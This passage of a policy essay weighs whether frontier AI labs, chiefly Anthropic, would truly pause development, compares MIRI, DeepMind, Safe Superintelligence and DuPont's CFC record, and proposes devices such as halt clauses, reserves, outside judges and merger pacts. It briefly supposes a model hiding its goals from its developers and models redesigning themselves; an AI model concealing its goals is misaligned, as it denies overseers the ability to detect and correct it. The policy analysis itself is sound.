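Sceptics noticed that Anthropic called for an industry-wide pause just as it was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion (Fortune, 2026). Warning that a product may soon be able to redesign itself also implies that the product is very powerful, and if every lab slowed down equally, the leader would keep its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but objected to letting the company that was winning the race decide how the industry should regulate itself.

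Marketing is only part of the explanation. Amodei has worked on AI safety since 2016, and a company that only wanted to impress investors would be unlikely to invite outside evaluators to publish its failings. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, found "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the June essay (quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*). This seems right, since a founder who sincerely thinks the technology is extraordinarily powerful will also be good at selling it.

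A more troubling criticism is that Anthropic set a condition nobody can meet. A promise to stop once every serious competitor has verifiably stopped requires nothing of the company if verification is decades away. The July statement drew a similar complaint, that the industry was asking Washington to halt work the industry could halt itself. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) said this complaint had merit, as did accusations of virtue signalling and naivety about China. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic".

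Anthropic's warning in its listing papers that it will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement is consistent with its June offer. The company plans to race while others race and expects to slow down if the others slow down. But its shareholders invested in a company that expects to race, so they may object if that happens.

Defenders answer that only a lab could have made such an offer. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called on all labs to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but they had nothing to offer the labs in exchange, and no leading lab announced a pause in response. When Anthropic agreed to admit evaluators, its closest competitor promised within a day to follow. The Lawfare article described it as striking that a market leader had publicly said it was prepared to halt its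 most lucrative work if its competitors did too.

Amodei calls this effect a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice pushes others to copy it. He says that when new recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in it. The evaluators are a good example of what a frontier lab can do and an outsider can't. But Amodei also concedes that the effect works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the field. These concessions support having a lab near the frontier more than they support trying to stay ahead.

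### What would tell these readings apart

In both payoff tables, a lab that intends to race is better off if its rival slows down, so it has good reason to say it would slow down too. More essays and signatures would therefore do little to show whether a lab means it. Sceptics and defenders need to look for actions that would put a lab at a disadvantage if it didn't mean what it said.

The waiting period is the simplest test of a lab's sincerity. Amodei thinks 60 to 90 days would be right for everyone, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, presumably because it fears falling behind. If OpenAI and Google adopted 60 days and let embedded evaluators confirm it, that fear would mostly disappear, and Anthropic would lengthen its own wait if it were sincere. Staying at 14 days would show that its rivals' behaviour was never the real obstacle. The same test applies to OpenAI, since Altman has said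 that labs needn't wait for legislation.

Anthropic could also make its offer precise by naming the labs that would have to slow down, the evidence it would accept and the length of the first pause. It could let inspectors test their methods in its data centres before any agreement exists. A company using an impossible condition to avoid slowing down would have no reason to help make that condition achievable. If Anthropic kept adding requirements as inspection improved, the sceptics would have a much stronger case.

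Congress may soon test the labs' support for a slowdown again. Legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and their leaders want to act, though the White House may resist (Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A bill might let the government stop an American lab's training run but not a Chinese lab's. If Anthropic supported that bill in full, it would be accepting a real risk of falling behind Chinese labs. If it again asked lawmakers to wait until harm had occurred, as it did in 2024, Amodei's November principles would look much less like a commitment. For OpenAI, a revealing sign would be whether Brockman and other executives paid for campaigns against the bill's sponsors.

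The earliest evidence could come in January, when Anthropic decides whether to resume the training it postponed. If it resumes on schedule, outsiders will learn little, because the safety work may be finished. If it extends the delay while a rival releases a better model, it will have kept waiting when it could have cited its own argument against pausing alone as a reason to resume.

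## Which ways of organising keep the choice to stop?

OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted to work at the frontier and still be free to leave it. Other people who worried about advanced AI organised themselves differently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no products, DeepMind sold itself to Google, and Safe Superintelligence planned to sell nothing until it reached its goal. None of these organisations has yet had to decide whether to halt a dangerous technology it was making, but the chemical company DuPont has, and its record covers the whole process from its promise to the phase-out.

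### MIRI: nothing to lose and nothing to pause

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, to speed up the development of advanced AI. He soon decided that such AI could be disastrous, and the institute spent most of the next two decades on the theory of how to control it. It was funded by donations and never trained a frontier model.

In 2023 MIRI changed strategy again. It explained in its newsletter the following year that its leaders had lost hope that anyone would learn to control AI in time, and had become relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. MIRI kept some technical research but gave priority to policy and public communication. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) described the new objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

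Such a change would be very hard for a frontier lab. MIRI had no shareholders or customers to object, though it did need donors to pay for the new work. At the end of 2024, it had enough money for about two years and was unsure who would fund it after that (MIRI, 2024). Its charitable status also limited what it could do in Washington, as one of its staff told Roko (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum.

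MIRI gave up the power to halt anything itself, so it had nothing to offer a lab in exchange for stopping. Its influence on public opinion is hard to measure. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a bestselling book in 2025 that argued for a global halt. But Senator Sanders promised a bill to pause AI a year later, after Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. People listened to Coxon because he had trained the models himself.

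MIRI's founder, Yudkowsky, also sped up the race despite staying out of it. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

### DeepMind: promises from a parent company

DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014 because Google could supply computing power and cash, so they would no longer have to raise money or find a product. They also asked for legal protection. According to 9to5Google, which drew on a profile in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement was supposed to prevent Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and to give an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created".

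On paper, this board could have withheld the most valuable technology in the world from the company that had paid for it. DeepMind would not say who its members were. Its leaders evidently thought the agreement was not enough, because they spent years negotiating for more independence. They proposed a partial spin-out, among other options, and a legal structure of the kind that non-profits use. Google ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*

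Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to compete with ChatGPT. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis became chair and handed day-to-day control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports directly to Google's chief executive. In *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, Nolan (2026) spoke to engineers who feared that the firewall between DeepMind and its parent was breaking down. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

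The ethics board's power depended on an event that was years away, which gave Google plenty of time to decide who sat on the board. OpenAI's right to cut Microsoft off once OpenAI had built AGI was also weakened, in 2025. In both cases the founders had reserved a power for the moment when the technology would be worth the most, and the other party had a strong reason to weaken it before then.

The sale did leave DeepMind inside a company that could afford to stop. Google makes most of its money from advertising, so a year without new AI models would hurt it much less than it would hurt Anthropic. DeepMind's founders gained a great deal of influence over how Google builds AI, but they can no longer make the decision to stop. That decision now belongs to Google's management and to Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold most of the votes in Google's parent company.

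### Safe Superintelligence: no products before the goal

When Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, he said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. He told Bloomberg that this would leave the company "fully insulated from the outside pressures" of running a large product, in remarks quoted in GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?* SSI's founding statement also promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

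SSI has so far kept to the plan, though Sutskever has become less sure of it. In November 2025 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether SSI still intended to go straight to superintelligence, and he replied, "Maybe." He liked being out of the "rat race", which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said SSI might release something earlier, because the work could take longer than he hoped and because people can't imagine powerful AI until they see it. He now put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance. When SSI announced a partnership with the chip company Nvidia in July 2026, it still described itself as having "one goal and one product" (NVIDIA (2026)). By mid-November it had released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026).

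SSI could probably afford a long halt. It has raised about $8 billion and employs roughly 50 people, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). Even at $2 million per employee, its staff would cost only $100 million a year. But it is unknown how much SSI has agreed to pay for computing, and this matters more since the Nvidia deal, which will increase its compute about tenfold.

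SSI avoided customers but still has investors. Nvidia put in a reported $5 billion (eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026)), and Globes expected it to recover the money by selling processors to SSI. Globes reported in August that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. One of them said a launch was only days away, but no launch followed. In 2025, SSI turned down Meta's offer to buy it, but Daniel Gross, one of its three founders, then left to work for Meta.

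It is uncertain whether a lab can stay near the frontier this way. Patel pointed out that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, when SSI had raised $3 billion in total. Sutskever answered that large labs use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. If he is wrong, SSI will need far more money, and investors may insist on a product.

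Secrecy also limits SSI's influence. If SSI stopped work because it found that its model was hiding its goals, other labs would not know what SSI had given up and might reasonably assume that its research had failed. SSI would have to reveal a good deal about the model before it could persuade anyone else to stop.

### DuPont: a promise that took 13 years

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1975 DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, said in newspaper advertisements that it was prepared to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone.

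DuPont then spent a decade opposing most restrictions. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Around 1980, when further rules seemed unlikely, DuPont largely gave up its research on substitutes. It also helped organise an industry alliance against regulation. Its position had some scientific support at the time, as the US National Academy of Sciences' estimate of eventual ozone loss fell from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984.

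A year later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Early in 1988, three senators asked DuPont to honour its promise. Its chairman replied on 4 March that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel of scientists led by NASA announced that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere, and nine days later DuPont said that it would phase out CFCs altogether.

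The panel's findings clearly affected the timing, but DuPont's position had also changed since 1975. The treaty would make its competitors cut production too, and it now expected to have substitutes to sell. Critics argue that DuPont stood to profit from a ban because it was ahead in developing substitutes. If so, the case is evidence that a company will abandon a dangerous product more readily when its rivals must do the same and it has something else to sell, but it is little evidence that companies will make sacrifices.

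Deciding to stop would be harder for an AI lab. CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, roughly 2% of DuPont's sales, whereas AI is Anthropic's whole business. DuPont also had time, and went on making CFCs for years after its announcement while the damage built up slowly. A lab whose models are about to start building their successors might have only months.

DuPont had kept the right to decide what counted as reputable evidence, so it could wait 13 years without admitting that it had broken its word.

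### What would raise the chance of stopping?

For a lab to stop when it should, someone has to recognise the danger, the leaders have to be willing to stop, enough staff have to accept the decision, and the company has to be able to pay its bills. If the chances of these are 50%, 50%, 80% and 90%, each given that the earlier ones have happened, the switching probability, *s*, is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 18%.

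Making the halt fully affordable would raise *s* only to 20%, while improving the chance of recognising the danger from 50% to 80% would raise it to 29%. Even if the lab did both and all its staff accepted the decision, *s* would reach only 40%, because its leaders would still refuse half the time. That is just below the 44% needed to justify founding a lab in the earlier example. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why a founder should first address whatever is most likely to prevent a halt, which for a rich company may not be a lack of money.

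### Halt clauses in compute contracts

A lab could negotiate the right to suspend some of its computing payments during a safety halt. This would make a halt cheaper, which would matter most to a lab with large bills and little cash.

The right to stop paying during a halt might add little to the price of a computing contract. For example, a lab might buy $70 billion of computing a year, with the right to stop paying for half of it during a one-year halt. If the supplier could rent out the unused $35 billion of capacity at half price, a halt would cost the supplier $17.5 billion. With a 5% chance of a halt each year, the supplier's expected annual loss would be about $900 million, or 1.25% of the lab's yearly payments. But if all the leading labs halted together, every supplier would have spare capacity and the rental price would collapse. Lenders who had financed the data centres would probably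 charge extra for that risk.

No frontier lab has published a contract with such a clause. The closest known arrangement is Anthropic's right to leave its SpaceX contracts at short notice, but SpaceX has the same right.

A halt clause needs to specify what happens to the chips, because a supplier such as Google could use the returned capacity to train its own models. The contract could restrict the idle chips to running existing models or to safety research, though the supplier would then want more money. A lab could later trade the clause away for a discount, and outsiders might never find out unless the lab had to publish any change.

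### Reserves large enough for a pause

A lab with a reserve does not need its suppliers' cooperation. MIRI had two years of funding, so it could keep working if donors disliked its new strategy. Anthropic has far more money than it would need for one year without revenue, but it has not set any of it aside for a halt.

By the earlier estimates, a complete halt from October 2026 would have required $89 billion for the first year. If Anthropic could earn 15% on that sum in its business but only 4% in government bonds, keeping the reserve would cost it about $10 billion a year. That is a lot to pay to prepare for a halt that may never happen, but a lab could reduce the cost by planning to keep selling its existing models during the halt.

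The lab could easily spend money in an ordinary bank account on something else. It could instead put the reserve in a separate trust that paid the company's bills only during a halt and whose trustees owned no shares in the company. But if the lab then ordered more computing, a halt would cost more and the reserve would cover less of it. On Anthropic's present contracts, the same year-long halt would cost about $135 billion if it began in October 2027. The rules would therefore have to require the lab to add to the reserve whenever it signed a large new contract.

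A reserve also does nothing to persuade leaders who, like Anthropic's, think that pausing alone would probably be a mistake.

### Triggers judged by outsiders

DuPont judged its own promise, and Anthropic judged its own models, under the pressure Karnofsky described. An outside judge would not lose money by finding a danger. The judge's decision could also make stopping easier for leaders, who could tell investors they had no choice.

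No frontier lab is known to have given an outsider the power to halt its training. Outside evaluators can only publish what they find, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the foundation that controls the company, so it is not an outsider. Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body for frontier models. Labs would submit their models to it up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* compares this body to FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, and argues that it would need a government agency above it, as FINRA has. Because the proposal covers models intended for release, it would not stop a lab from training a dangerous model or using it internally.

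A judge with real power would sometimes be wrong. A mistaken halt could cost a lab tens of billions of dollars, and its staff might then resist the next halt, even if the judge was right. The lab would also have to show the judge valuable secrets. To limit the damage, the judge could have the power to order a short pause immediately, perhaps for 30 days, but need a second panel's approval for anything longer.

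DeepMind's ethics board shows how a company could undo this device without formally abolishing it. Whoever appoints the judges can choose people who are unlikely to object. A lab could also withhold information from the judges or rewrite the trigger shortly before a model reaches it. To prevent this, the founders could let an independent body choose the judges and delay any rule change by a year. They should also tie the judges' power to tests that the lab will face soon, so that the judges start using it before the stakes become very high.

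### Shares that keep their value

Staff are more likely to accept a halt if it doesn't ruin them. A lab could promise to make up some of the fall in the value of their shares, up to a limit for each person. If Anthropic protected the first $2 million of shares for each of its roughly 5,300 employees and a halt cut the price by a quarter, it would owe at most $500,000 per person, or $2.65 billion in all. Making up the same loss on the shares that employees and the company are expected to give to charity would cost another $19 billion, so a lab might leave those shares out or cover only part of the loss.

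Altman's first plan for OpenAI came close to this idea. It would have paid researchers a reward that didn't depend on what they built, but OpenAI later gave its staff a stake in its profits. No frontier lab is known to protect its staff financially against a halt. Google's employees have some protection by accident, since their shares also depend on advertising and other businesses. But that steadiness can be a disadvantage in a race. In June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who helped lead its Gemini models, to OpenAI, and in the same week it lost John Jumper, one of the inventors of its protein-structure system AlphaFold, to Anthropic. Engineers told Nolan that one reason for such departures was the chance to get shares in rivals before those companies went public.

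If the share price fell for ordinary reasons, the guarantee could also give employees an incentive to persuade their managers to describe a commercial setback as a safety halt. An outside judge would therefore have to confirm the reason for any halt. The guarantee would have to be in employees' contracts from the start, so that the board could not cancel it after a halt began.

### Agreements to merge

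Leaders who refuse to stop usually say a rival is too close behind. Merging with that rival would remove this reason. If a lab is one month ahead of its nearest rival and six months ahead of the next, it can pause for only a month before losing its lead. If it merges with the nearest rival, the combined lab can pause for six months. A merger could therefore make leaders more willing to halt, which neither reserves nor halt clauses can do.

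OpenAI's Charter promised something similar, but OpenAI never agreed terms with another lab, and its directors' talks with Anthropic in November 2023 ended without an agreement. Two labs that wanted a promise they could rely on would have to settle in advance how to value their shares, who would run the combined company, and what would trigger the merger. They would also need permission from competition authorities. The labs could not finish most of this work during an emergency.

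Google's merger of DeepMind and Google Brain shows that two large AI labs can combine quickly if one company owns both. Google merged them to compete harder, so a merger does not by itself make labs slow down. A merger agreement meant to do that would have to require the new lab to use a set amount of the combined lead for safety work. The merger would still concentrate a great deal of power in one company and leave one fewer rival able to expose its mistakes.

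Either lab could avoid the merger by denying that the trigger had been met, unless an outsider decided whether it had been. Staff who disliked the merger could also leave and start another lab, as OpenAI staff did when they founded Anthropic.
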